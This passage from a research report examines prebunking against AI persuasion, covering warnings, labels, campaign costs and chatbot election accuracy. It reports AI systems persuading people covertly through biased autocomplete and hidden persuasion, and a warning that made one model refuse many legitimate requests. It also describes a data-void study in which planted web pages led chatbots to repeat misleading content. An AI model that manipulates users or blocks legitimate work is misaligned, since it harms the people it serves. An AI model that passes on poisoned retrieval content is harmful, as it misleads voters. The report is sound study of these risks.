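| --- | --- | --- |
| Passage discrediting AI, before the article | 30% | No (p = 0.07) |
| Debunking, after the article | 43% | Yes |
| Both | 76% | Yes |

These results suggest that debunking and advance warnings work best together. After both, people's answers did not differ significantly from those of a control group that had read no misinformation, although about a quarter of the article's influence may have remained. The results are weaker evidence that debunking works and warnings don't, because the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.41), and with about 100 people per group, an effect as large as the passage's would be missed more often than not.

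Spearing and colleagues suggest that many readers distrusted AI but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the argument. In McGuire's terms, the passage gave readers a motive to resist, and the debunking gave them some of the material they needed to do so. An issue-based inoculation could provide that material before they read the argument, but the experiments did not include one.

### Labels and bias warnings that failed

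Merely labelling a message as AI-written is weaker still. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

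The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but the label did not significantly change how persuasive the message was, how accurate people thought it was, or whether they would share it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect on support by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label could therefore have reduced persuasion by up to about 18%, but the interval excludes a reduction by half.

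This was not a strict test of warnings. Readers had less reason to resist because calling the model an "expert" partly recommends it, and because the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that readers find logical, fact-based writing credible whoever wrote it.

The research survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier studies gave mixed results. In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that how persuasive people think a message is doesn't necessarily show how much it persuades them.

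The state laws that require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with a bot are therefore unlikely to make the bot much less persuasive. Disclosure has other benefits, such as letting voters choose whether to talk to a bot.

The most discouraging result comes from a writing assistant that doesn't openly argue with anyone. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), people wrote short essays with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences, always favouring one side. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two experiments, which involved 2,582 people. In the first, the tool moved opinions on standardised tests by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no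 suggestions, and the tool had more influence than a list of the same arguments.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers told some participants about the tool's bias before they wrote, and others afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in attitudes.

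### Why some warnings work and others don't

These are the results of the warnings and labels that people saw in advance, leaving out the LLMimic game because its outcome was on a different scale:

| Study | Warning or label | AI influence | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have motives to persuade | Political conversation | A quarter to a half |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT is biased against your party | Conversation correcting a belief | 23% to 28% |
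| Spearing and colleagues, first experiment | AI is biased and makes things up | Article | About 11% (n.s.) |
| Spearing and colleagues, second experiment | The same, plus fake evidence and hidden agendas | Article | About 30% (n.s.) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote this | Short message | None found |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The suggestions are biased | Writing tool | None found |

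Timing does not explain the pattern. In all these experiments, people saw the warning or label with the AI's text or shortly before it. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings work only if they appear alongside the biased suggestions. That could be true of a writing tool, where a person makes dozens of small decisions after reading the warning, but Orchinik and Rand's participants also read their warning only once, at the start.

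A more promising explanation is that people resist a text when they think someone is trying to persuade them, but not just because a machine wrote it. That would explain why the warning about motives worked and the label about authorship had no effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings worked better than their even-handed notice, and Spearing and colleagues' passage seemed to work better once it mentioned people with hidden agendas, though that comparison is across two experiments with different articles.

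But intention can't be the whole explanation, because the writing tool's users learned that it was biased and it influenced them anyway. Pointing out a source's poor record can also work without any suggestion of bad intent. *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024), cited by Spearing and colleagues, found that people relied less on false information about invented events when they learned of the source's conflict of interest or poor record. In that study people learned about the source's faults after the false information, when they knew which claims to doubt.

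The third possibility is that conversation gives people a chance to use the warning. They can object, ask for the other side, and notice when the chatbot avoids a question. The longer and more argumentative replies in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment are consistent with this. An article doesn't respond to objections, and the writing tool gave users no one to argue with, since the essay was their own. If this is right, interactivity makes chatbots more persuasive but also gives warned users more ways to resist.

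Conversation isn't essential, however. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that emphasising how often an AI was wrong made people less likely to follow its incorrect suggestions in a medical task. Presumably it helped that participants had a specific decision to make each time and could ignore the AI.

Older research on forewarning suggests that a warning's effect also depends on how much people care about the subject. In their synthesis, Wood and Quinn conclude that a warning can threaten either a person's attitudes or their self-image. When a subject matters to people and has immediate consequences, or once the appeal arrives, they tend to think of reasons for their own view and resist. When they care less, a warning can move them towards the expected appeal before they hear it. One reason may be that they don't want to look gullible, and if they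 have already changed their view, they can tell themselves that nobody persuaded them.

This could help explain the null result for labels, because Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people have firm views. It doesn't explain the result for the writing tool, since many people care about the death penalty.

The theory also suggests a risk in mass campaigns that warn people chatbots will try to convince them of a particular claim. Many of the people reached would never meet such a chatbot, and the warning might nudge the less interested ones towards the claim. A general warning that names no claim avoids this risk, and in Orchinik and Rand's experiment it protected people about as well as the specific one.

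The combination of intent and conversation fits best of these explanations, but the studies also differ in their topics, models and wording. An experiment could settle much of this by giving everyone the same arguments, as either an article or a conversation, and randomly assigning them to see a label, a warning about errors, a warning about motives or nothing first.

Trust in AI is a poor measure of whether a defence works. Spearing and colleagues' passage reduced trust, but in the first experiment it did not reduce the article's influence. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced persuasion without significantly reducing trust.

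### The missing trial

Warnings are only one part of an inoculation, and the other parts might add a good deal of protection. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes inoculating people against AI influence by letting them experience AI's failures, first in creative tasks where mistakes do little harm and then in tasks with more at stake. Komissarov argues that having believed one of AI's made-up claims protects people more than hearing about such claims. He describes the idea as untested and supports it only with informal observations from teaching. He also doubts that short formats such as 90-second videos will be enough. Orchinik and Rand's few sentences did help without any such experience, though only for the length of a conversation.

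A direct test would start with a complete inoculation delivered by AI. For example, a chatbot could make a one-sided case for something harmless using only true statements, then reveal what it had left out and explain how to ask for the other side. Several days later, participants would discuss a different, political subject with a chatbot designed to change their minds and able to respond to whatever they said.

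The trial would need at least three groups to show whether the inoculation improves on a short warning enough to justify its length: one that receives the inoculation, one that reads only a short warning on the same day, and one that receives neither. Within each group, some people should talk to a chatbot that makes a misleading case and others to one that corrects a real mistake. A good inoculation would make the misleading chatbot less persuasive without weakening the correction. Researchers should measure what people believe as well as whether they noticed the manipulation. They should avoid quizzing people straight after the lesson, because the practice would make its effect last longer.

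Such a trial would have to be large. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, individual changes in opinion had a standard deviation of roughly 24 points. With that much variation, a trial would need about 2,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point reduction in persuasion. If the protection had faded to one point by the time of the conversation, the trial would need four times as many. Averaging the answers to several questions on each subject would help. The housing experiment did this, and its scores varied only about half as much, which cuts the number of people needed to about a quarter.

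## How many people AI-delivered prebunking could reach

AI makes prebunking messages very cheap to write, translate and update, but it helps much less with getting people's attention. Showing a prebunking video on Instagram cost less than a cent per showing, but about 16 cents for each person who watched at least half of it. A short notice inside a chatbot would probably protect far more of the people who need it, because they would see it just before a persuasive conversation. However, the company running the chatbot would have to agree to show it.

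### What an impression buys

Advertisers usually pay by the impression, which is one appearance of an advertisement on someone's screen. For the yoga video on Instagram, van der Linden and colleagues report a price of $8.25 per thousand impressions. That makes about $7,300 for the whole campaign, which works out as follows:

| Stage | Number | Cost of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impressions | 889,336 | 0.8 cents |
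| People reached | 375,597 | 2 cents |
| People who watched at least half the video | 45,285 | 16 cents |
| Clicks on the advertisement | 3,324 | $2.21 |

The number of impressions overstates how many people the video treated. The average user accounted for 2.4 impressions, and Instagram recorded only 472,612 video plays, so in nearly half the impressions the video apparently didn't start. Most people who saw it start then scrolled on.

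Not everyone who watches a lesson learns from it. If the video caused the whole 21-point gap between viewers and the control group, each additional correct answer cost about 76 cents. If the true gain was 4.5 points, the most that the YouTube trial supports, each one cost $3.60. Both figures are far below the $48 to $74 that AI persuasion is estimated to cost per persuaded voter, but teaching someone to name a manipulation technique achieves much less than changing a vote.

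Better videos can lower the cost. In pilot tests of three versions, 14%, 5% and 9% of plays got at least halfway. The pilots ran on different dates, so different audiences may explain some of the variation. AI could produce dozens of versions for a test like this, which is probably the best way for it to improve attention. However, people won't necessarily learn the most from the version they watch longest.

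How much viewers learn also varies between campaigns. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* describes a campaign from July 2024 in which local influencers used humour to explain three disinformation techniques. Viewers became 8.7% better at recognising them, compared with 5.4% in a German campaign in 2023, 1.8% in an Indonesian one and 1.5% in the campaign around the European elections. Moonshot credits the influencers and a message of national solidarity for the larger improvement, although the campaign did not test either separately.

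Much of the Ukrainian gain came from a video on astroturfing, which means faking a grassroots movement. That video raised recognition by 17.8%, so if the three videos count equally, the other two averaged about 4%. Moonshot suggests that the astroturfing video gave Ukrainians a label for something they already saw often. In that case, the quiz partly measured whether people had learned a new word.

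Moonshot estimates that 495,000 Ukrainians became better at spotting manipulation. That is a third of its estimate for the European campaign, even though the Ukrainian campaign taught each viewer much more.

### What AI saves

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, which is about three-quarters of an English word. Prices differ widely between models. At illustrative prices of $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, having a model read 4,000 words of facts and examples and write a 600-word prebunking article costs about 2 cents. Showing an advertisement for the article 100,000 times, at the Instagram price, costs $825.

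A conversation costs more because the model has to reread its instructions and the earlier messages before every reply. If a chatbot gives ten replies of 200 words each and reads 4,000 words before each one, it reads about 53,000 tokens and writes about 2,700, which costs 16 cents. A chatbot with three agents, like the one in the Caltech trial, could cost up to three times as much. With a model at a tenth of the assumed price, the single-agent conversation would cost less than 2 cents.

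Finding someone to have the conversation costs more than running the model. At $2.21 per click, a conversation that starts from an Instagram advertisement costs about $2.37, even if everyone who clicks goes on to chat. A free model would cut that by only 7%.

Moonshot and its partners produced the European campaign's videos in 27 languages, but the main advertising ran in only five countries, so translation wasn't what limited the campaign. AI translation would matter more to a small charity or a local election office without Google as a partner.

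Writing quickly is more valuable when the rumours are new. A month before the vote, *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms* (Brouard and Harper, 2026) described the false claims that American voters were likely to see. This was possible because election misinformation often follows the same pattern from one cycle to the next. Officials could therefore write many of their prebunking articles months ahead, with or without AI.

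Speed matters more when disinformation is unexpected. A Spanish fact-checker told Moonshot that one of the best examples of a disinformation campaign had appeared the day before an election. An AI system could draft a response within minutes, but somebody would still have to check and distribute it. The Instagram campaign took six days to reach its audience, and the researchers already had Meta's approval to advertise on social issues. A newcomer would presumably need to get that approval first.

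Reminders add to distribution costs rather than writing costs. If a technique-based video needs repeating every two weeks, at 16 cents a time, a year of protection costs about $4 per person, assuming the same people watch every time.

### Who would talk to a protective chatbot

People who won't discuss politics with a persuasive chatbot may not want a lesson from a protective one either. There seem to be no public usage figures for a prebunking chatbot outside a study, but related figures suggest that few people would use one voluntarily:

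- At most 0.9% of the people whom the Instagram advertisement reached clicked on it.
- Over a million people visited the website of the European campaign, or about 0.8% of the 120 million it reached.
- The researchers who tested hidden persuasion invited nearly five million voters to use a free general-purpose chatbot and ended up with 3,160 in the experiment, about one in 1,600, although they paid users.
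- One campaign-texting firm had about one conversation for every hundred texts it sent.

These figures measure different things, but all suggest that an invitation brings in about 1% of people or fewer. Some of those who accept will then lose interest. Even among the paid participants in the Caltech trial, 31% of those assigned to the chatbot sent fewer than three messages.

The Caltech team's public tool, which Savat describes, drafts prebunking articles, so it is mainly useful to people who write them. Even if many election offices used it, that wouldn't show how many voters read the articles.

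Low interest in political chatbots also limits how many people an attacker can reach through them. Someone who never answers a political chatbot doesn't need protection from it, though they may still read AI-written posts or get a slanted answer to an everyday question. Many people bring politics to the chatbots they already use. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported in October that some voters were asking AI to research their ballots and even decide whom to vote for. Adding protection to those chatbots is therefore more promising than building a separate one and hoping people visit it.

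### How much protection that adds up to

Consider people who have a conversation with a chatbot that is trying to change their political views. The average protection that a prebunking campaign gives them is

q × r × m × d

where q is the share of them who took in the message beforehand, r is the fraction by which it reduces persuasion when fresh, m is the share of its effect that remains by the time of the conversation, and d is how far the chatbot would have moved an unprotected person.

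In the experiments on short warnings, the chatbot moved unwarned people by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the headline estimate is that a warning reduced this shift by 48%. Nobody has measured what share of people a public campaign would reach or how much of the warning's effect would remain. If it reached a fifth of the people who talk to the chatbot and half of its effect remained, it would reduce the average shift by 0.2 × 0.48 × 0.5 × 8.4, or about 0.4 points, leaving 8.0 points.

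The table varies the two assumptions. The last column uses an r of 0.25, because the warnings reduced persuasion by only about a quarter when measured directly in points:

| Scenario | q | m | Protection if r = 0.48 (points) | Protection if r = 0.25 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting assumptions | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Most of the effect has faded | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
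| Nothing has faded | 0.2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Few people took in the message | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Everyone took in the message | 1 | 0.5 | 2.02 | 1.05 |
| Notice inside the chatbot | 0.8 | 1 | 3.23 | 1.68 |

Because the formula is a product, doubling any factor doubles the protection, but q can increase the most. Under the starting assumptions, reaching everyone would multiply the protection by five. Perfect memory would double it, and a message that blocked all persuasion would roughly double it.

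Advertising would be unlikely to raise q even to the assumed fifth. If an advertisement reaches half of the population and 12% of them watch it, q is 0.06, as in the fourth row. If it reached everyone and the same 12% watched, q would still be only 0.12. Making a 20-second advertisement unskippable would raise q, but Moonshot found that people benefited less from its 20-second videos than from its 50-second ones.

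The calculation also makes assumptions that favour advertising. The 0.48 figure comes from paid participants who read a warning just before talking to the chatbot, and there is no evidence that half-watching a video has a similar effect. The calculation assumes that people who take in the message are as likely as anyone else to meet the chatbot, and as easy to persuade. If the most persuadable people miss the message, the protection is lower than calculated.

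The average across the whole population is much smaller, because most people never have such a conversation. If one person in a hundred does, 0.4 points becomes 0.004. An advertiser can't tell who those people will be, so the 16 cents per viewer becomes $16 for each viewer who later needs the lesson. Even less is at stake when the chatbot seldom gets a chance to raise the subject, as in the eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion.

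### Comparing the channels

A notice inside a chatbot does well in the table because it goes only to people who are using one and because its effect has no time to fade. The other channels have different strengths:

| Channel | When people see the message | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertisements | Days or weeks before | Can reach millions quickly | Most people don't watch |
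| Schools | Months or years before | Pupils can't scroll past a lesson | Misses most adults |
| Election offices | When a voter looks something up | Authoritative local facts | Depends on voters looking |
| Notices on social platforms | Next to the content | Appear automatically | The platform decides |
| Notices inside chatbots | Just before or during a conversation | Right people, right moment | The operator may be the persuader |

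Schools solve the problem of getting people's attention, and a teacher can repeat a lesson every year. A 15-minute game like LLMimic would fit easily into a class. PERIL's *Prebunking Against Online Hate* reports that the lab's real-world campaigns have reached more than 330,000 young people through exhibits and other channels, though it doesn't define "reached". Moonshot aimed its European campaign at people over 45, partly because they are harder to reach than young people in full-time education and more likely to vote.

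Voters increasingly ask a chatbot about voting rather than their election office, which knows the local rules. *Should you ask AI about voting?* (ABC News, July 2026) described election officials as cautious about this, though some saw an opportunity. An office that supplies accurate information to chatbot companies could reach voters who never visit its website.

Social platforms can show a notice far more often than anyone could afford to advertise. YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026) counts the impressions of three kinds of message in the European Union in the second half of 2025:

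| Message | Impressions |
| --- | --- |
| *Hit Pause* and other media literacy campaigns | 174 million |
| Information panels with background on a topic | 4,986 million |
| Labels on altered or synthetic content | 5,334 million |

*Hit Pause* is the closest of these to prebunking. It has run since 2022, and some of its videos explain manipulation tactics such as emotional language and cherry-picking. Over six months, it had less than one impression for every two people in the EU, and those impressions would have cost about $1.4 million at the Instagram price. The panels appeared 29 times as often, because YouTube adds them automatically to search results and relevant videos. The labels appeared most often of all, but in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labelling a text as AI-written did not make it less persuasive.

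A chatbot could display a notice with the kind of warning that worked, about the motives a persuasive AI might have, but the company would then be warning users about its own product. A company that secretly instructed its chatbot to argue for one side would be unlikely to disclose this in a notice. A political campaign texting voters would also have little reason to include a warning unless the law required one, and anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the notice out.

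The conflict can arise without any plan to manipulate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another Democrat, Nithya Raman, to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. Pratt lost, and both Bass and Raman advanced. The voter had asked for advice and may have been happy with it, but the same chatbot would have given both the recommendation and any warning about it.

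A notice would therefore work best against persuasion that the operator did not intend or would like to prevent. For other persuasion, someone else would have to show the notice, such as the maker of the user's phone or web browser. That company would need a way to recognise political conversations, which raises privacy problems.

### Who supports it in 2025 and 2026

Technology companies had a political reason to like prebunking. When Google was about to launch its German campaign, Sander van der Linden, who worked with Google on it and was advising Meta, told Fortune (2023) that prebunking lets companies avoid touchy subjects that are easily politicised. For example, Google can show a video on scapegoating without deciding which politician is lying.

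That reason still holds, but the companies have since cut back on related work. Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025 (Poynter, 2025). That summer, Google removed fact-check summaries from its search results, calling the change a minor clean-up. In October, Google also stopped funding Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. The charity had received more than £1 million from Google in the previous year, directly or through funds Google supports (Full Fact, 2025).

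These cuts affect prebunking because it depends on people to notice rumours and establish the facts, even when an AI does the writing. Fact-checkers, including the news agency AFP and Poland's Demagog, were partners in the European campaign.

Google has not dropped prebunking itself. Its Jigsaw unit funded the 2025 Instagram trial, and *Hit Pause* was still running at the end of that year. But funding a trial is a much smaller commitment than paying to repeat a lesson to tens of millions of people.

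AI companies prepared for the 2026 US midterms mainly by supplying voting information and watching for misuse:

- OpenAI added information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that works with election officials, to ChatGPT. In an October update, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) said that this covered registration, deadlines and voting locations, in several languages.
- OpenAI also opened an Election Operations Center to look for misinformation and misuse of its tools until officials had counted all the votes, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026). ChatGPT relied on the Associated Press for results.
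- Anthropic added banners to Claude that sent users to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. Tech Policy Press reports that a sample banner also included a caution about information from the chatbot itself.

Anthropic also tested Claude with more than 600 questions about the midterms. Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them, and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. This shows that the models usually looked for current information, but not that their answers were correct.

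Accurate voting information can work like issue-based prebunking, since someone who already knows the deadline is less likely to believe a false one, but it does little against a chatbot arguing about taxes or immigration. The Claude banner comes closest to a forewarning, though its caution is about errors rather than the possibility that an AI might be trying to change the user's mind. The banners still show that a company can put a notice in front of people who ask about an election.

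Government support is uneven. Ukraine's state Center for Countering Disinformation was a partner in the 2024 campaign. In the United States, the federal web page that supplied the facts for the Caltech team's first trial is no longer online.

The European Union has gone furthest in holding platforms accountable. Its voluntary code on disinformation became part of the Digital Services Act framework in July 2025. According to the European Commission, signatories now face independent annual audits, and the largest platforms must report every six months. The code calls for figures on the effects of their media literacy campaigns. YouTube reported the number of impressions in each country, which does not measure whether anyone learned to resist manipulation.

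## What could go wrong when counter-persuasion is automated

The best-documented risk is that chatbots make factual errors. They now reject most well-known falsehoods, but they still get voting rules wrong and sometimes repeat new rumours before anyone has checked them. There is much less evidence for the other risks, such as hardening people's beliefs or exposing their political conversations. Using a fixed, reviewed text avoids most of the technical problems, but it doesn't settle who should decide what the text says.

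### Mistakes about news and voting

In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union press release, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 20% had major errors, such as invented details or outdated information.

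A prebunking chatbot for elections would face questions more like those in a June 2026 test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models with 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish. Fifteen were ordinary questions, such as those about registration and postal voting. In English, 71% of answers to these were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, the figures were 55% and 18%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best in English (89% accurate and complete) and Meta's Muse Spark did worst (61%), twice giving the wrong date for Election Day.

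The other five questions for each state assumed a false or misleading claim was true, and the models handled these much better. None endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time, though Muse Spark and Gemini often hedged. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* also found that models consistently rejected eleven common vaccine myths, though their answers were rather hard to read. The models are therefore better at recognising a familiar falsehood than at explaining the local rules that refute it, and a prebunking message about elections has to do both.

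Two other tests from 2026 add to the picture. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Failure rates vary widely, largely because the researchers counted different things:

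| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EBU, news | Any significant problem, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| EBU, news | A major error | 20% |
| Forum AI, elections | Any failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Forum AI, elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, voting (English) | Outdated or wrong | 12% |
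| NPR and NewsGuard, foreign propaganda | No clear rebuttal of the false story | About 25% |

The 12% may overstate the problem nationally, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or disputes. Chatbots have also improved a lot. PBS reported that Google's chatbot got nearly two-thirds of election questions wrong in a test from early 2024, whereas the Gemini model in the 2026 test gave accurate and complete answers 84% of the time. The tests used different questions, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

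In NPR's test, chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, so someone who wants to check a rumour may do better with a chatbot than without one. But a prebunking service should meet a higher standard, because it approaches people who did not ask for information. If it gives a voter the wrong deadline, it introduces an error the voter might never have encountered otherwise.

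### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day. Independent researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for using fake whistleblowers, according to *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

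Almost 24 hours later, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard asked about it. Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, also repeated it, citing pages that didn't mention the matter. Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms the month before. NewsGuard's test shows that the tools could mislead voters, but it didn't measure how many voters asked and got such an answer.

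The timing is a problem for AI-delivered prebunking, whose main advantage is speed. Fact-checkers responded quickly. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), dated 21 October, reports that the real man whose identity the video used said he was not the person in it. But a system that had drafted a warning a few hours earlier would have found the accusation online and little to refute it. It might have repeated the accusation, as the chatbots did, or called the video fake without any grounds. Calling it fake would have been correct this time, but doing the same with the next accusation would do serious harm if that accusation were true.

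CFR doubts that Storm-1516 was deliberately targeting chatbots, but somebody who did so could probably succeed. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested data voids, which are subjects on which little reliable information exists. The researchers created 56 of them, published one misleading page for each, and asked three chatbots about them. The planted page turned up in 31% of the answers. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used, so in about a fifth of all the tests, a chatbot passed it on without one. These figures apply only to obscure subjects, and to users whom somebody has already prompted to ask about them.

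*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models with web search often answer from the short extracts in the search results without opening the page, so they can repeat a misleading extract in their answer.

The Caltech chatbot avoided this route because it drew on prepared articles and official facts. Such a chatbot can't address a new rumour until a person adds material about it, but this is probably still the right choice for a prebunking service. Relying on prepared material also makes the cuts to fact-checking more harmful, because fact-checks greatly improved models' answers once they had entered the training data, according to research cited by NPR.

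### Inoculating the models

If a short lesson helps people resist misinformation, it might also help the language model meant to protect them. The results are encouraging when the model only has to judge claims, but much less so when it has to act.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, grouped the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims into 13 types. They then had GPT-4o-mini rate how believable it found claims about events after its training data ended. GPT-4o wrote the false claims, and the true ones came from news outlets and official sources. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o-mini initially rated the true claims 0.77 points more believable than the false ones. Briefing it on the 13 types and reminding it that using a persuasion strategy doesn't make a claim false widened the gap to 2.06 points.

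The briefing helped a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only when it included the reminder. On claims about which the model had no reliable knowledge, the briefing without the reminder halved the gap between its ratings of true and false claims, from 0.88 to 0.44 points, because the model rated true claims lower and false ones the same as before. With the reminder, the gap was 1.96 points. A single sentence can therefore determine whether a briefing improves or worsens a model's judgment. But an AI wrote all of the false claims and none of the true ones, so the briefing may have worked partly by helping the models recognise GPT-4o's style.

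Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tested whether models that can use tools would act on false information. They gave five models 196 false notices, for example about payments or changed schedules, and a genuine counterpart to each. The models first rated a notice's credibility and then received a request to do what it asked. These are the shares of requests they carried out, with and without a plain forewarning:

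| Model | False notices | False notices, with warning | Genuine notices | Genuine notices, with warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The warning made the newest model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, much safer but much less useful. If 50 of 1,000 notices were false, the warning would prevent 11 harmful actions and block about 390 legitimate ones. Fuller prebunking messages with misleading examples and refutations did no better than the warning on any of the five models.

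Recognising a falsehood also didn't reliably stop a model from acting on it. After rating a notice untrustworthy, models still carried out between 27% and 99% of the requests. An automated system that monitors rumours and publishes its own warnings would therefore need a separate check before it acts.

Training worked better than prompting. Kanaan and colleagues trained two of the models to refuse false notices and carry out genuine ones. On real scam messages and false claims, the rate of harmful actions fell from 78% to 27% for Llama and from 87% to 16% for Gemma 2 9B, although Gemma also became less willing to carry out genuine requests. The protection was weaker when the researchers didn't first ask the models to rate credibility, which an ordinary user wouldn't do.

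### Who decides what is false

The operator of a prebunking system chooses which claims it refutes. The chatbot in the DebunkBot trial ran on a single paragraph of instructions, with a blank for the belief it should argue against. An operator can fill in a true belief as easily as a false one, and chatbots are about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at correcting them.

Company safeguards against such a reversal are uneven. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, ChatGPT and Claude produced no health disinformation on request, while Grok complied with 63% of direct requests.

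An operator's choices can be political even when it means no harm. In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) had models analyse the intentions behind a text before judging whether it was disinformation, which improved detection in English by an average of 9% over competing methods. Their list of malicious intentions includes undermining the credibility of public institutions and changing political views. The researchers labelled intentions only in articles that fact-checking experts had already judged to be disinformation. A model assessing a new article doesn't have that judgment, and legitimate writing can also match the list, since an honest investigation of a corrupt ministry undermines its credibility, and an opposition leaflet does the same and changes political views.

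There is a reasonable case for each of the possible operators:

- Public bodies answer to voters or elected officials, and on some questions they are the best source. But a government has an interest in which claims about it people believe, and a new one can change or remove the facts.
- Independent groups, such as fact-checkers and universities, have less at stake in an election. However, they depend on funders, as Full Fact found when Google withdrew its support.
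- AI companies can reach people at the moment they need a warning. They also profit from the product that the warning is about.

Election officials could supply the facts, an independent group could write and sign the message, and companies could display it unchanged. Splitting the work this way would limit what any one of them could do alone. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) calls for an independent advisory board to consider which topics it is ethical to try to persuade people about.

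Some critics would object to automated prebunking no matter who ran it. They see a campaign to change what the public believes as propaganda, and consider it paternalistic to assume that people need protection from arguments. Supporters can answer that inoculation gives people reasons they are free to reject. This is a good answer to the charge that prebunking is inherently manipulative, but the objection is still stronger against inoculation than against ordinary debate, because people first hear the claim from its opponent, in a deliberately weakened version. That does no harm when the claim is an invented headline about yoga and cancer, but with a serious argument it amounts to teaching people a caricature before they have heard the original.

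The method also works for people with bad aims. A politician who expects a damaging but true story can warn supporters about a coming smear, describe a weak version of the story and refute it. Inoculation theory gives no reason to expect this to build less resistance than an honest refutation would.

Consent matters as well. Wardle and colleagues point to an experiment in which researchers used AI to persuade members of r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, without permission and against the forum's rules. The University of Zurich's ethics board quickly condemned it. A government or company that did the same for a good cause would face the same objection, and people who found out could lose trust in its honest messages.

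### Whether teaching techniques is neutral

Supporters of technique-based inoculation reply that if a lesson only explains how manipulation works, nobody has to decide which claims are false. Claims that experts disputed but that later proved true are a good test of this argument.

In March 2020, the World Health Organization stated as fact on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. In July, 239 scientists signed a public appeal to take airborne transmission seriously, and the organisation later accepted that it happens. An AI system that wrote issue-based prebunking from official answers in the spring of 2020 would have taught millions of people to reject a true claim. A lesson on manipulation techniques would not have contained this error.

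The lesson might still have favoured one side. The scientists' claim was frightening, relied on their authority and implied that officials were wrong. Guo and colleagues found appeals to authority in about 65% of fact-checked claims and appeals to fear in 30%, and they told participants how common each strategy is. True claims also cite authorities and frighten people, so these percentages alone don't show that either appeal is a sign of falsehood.

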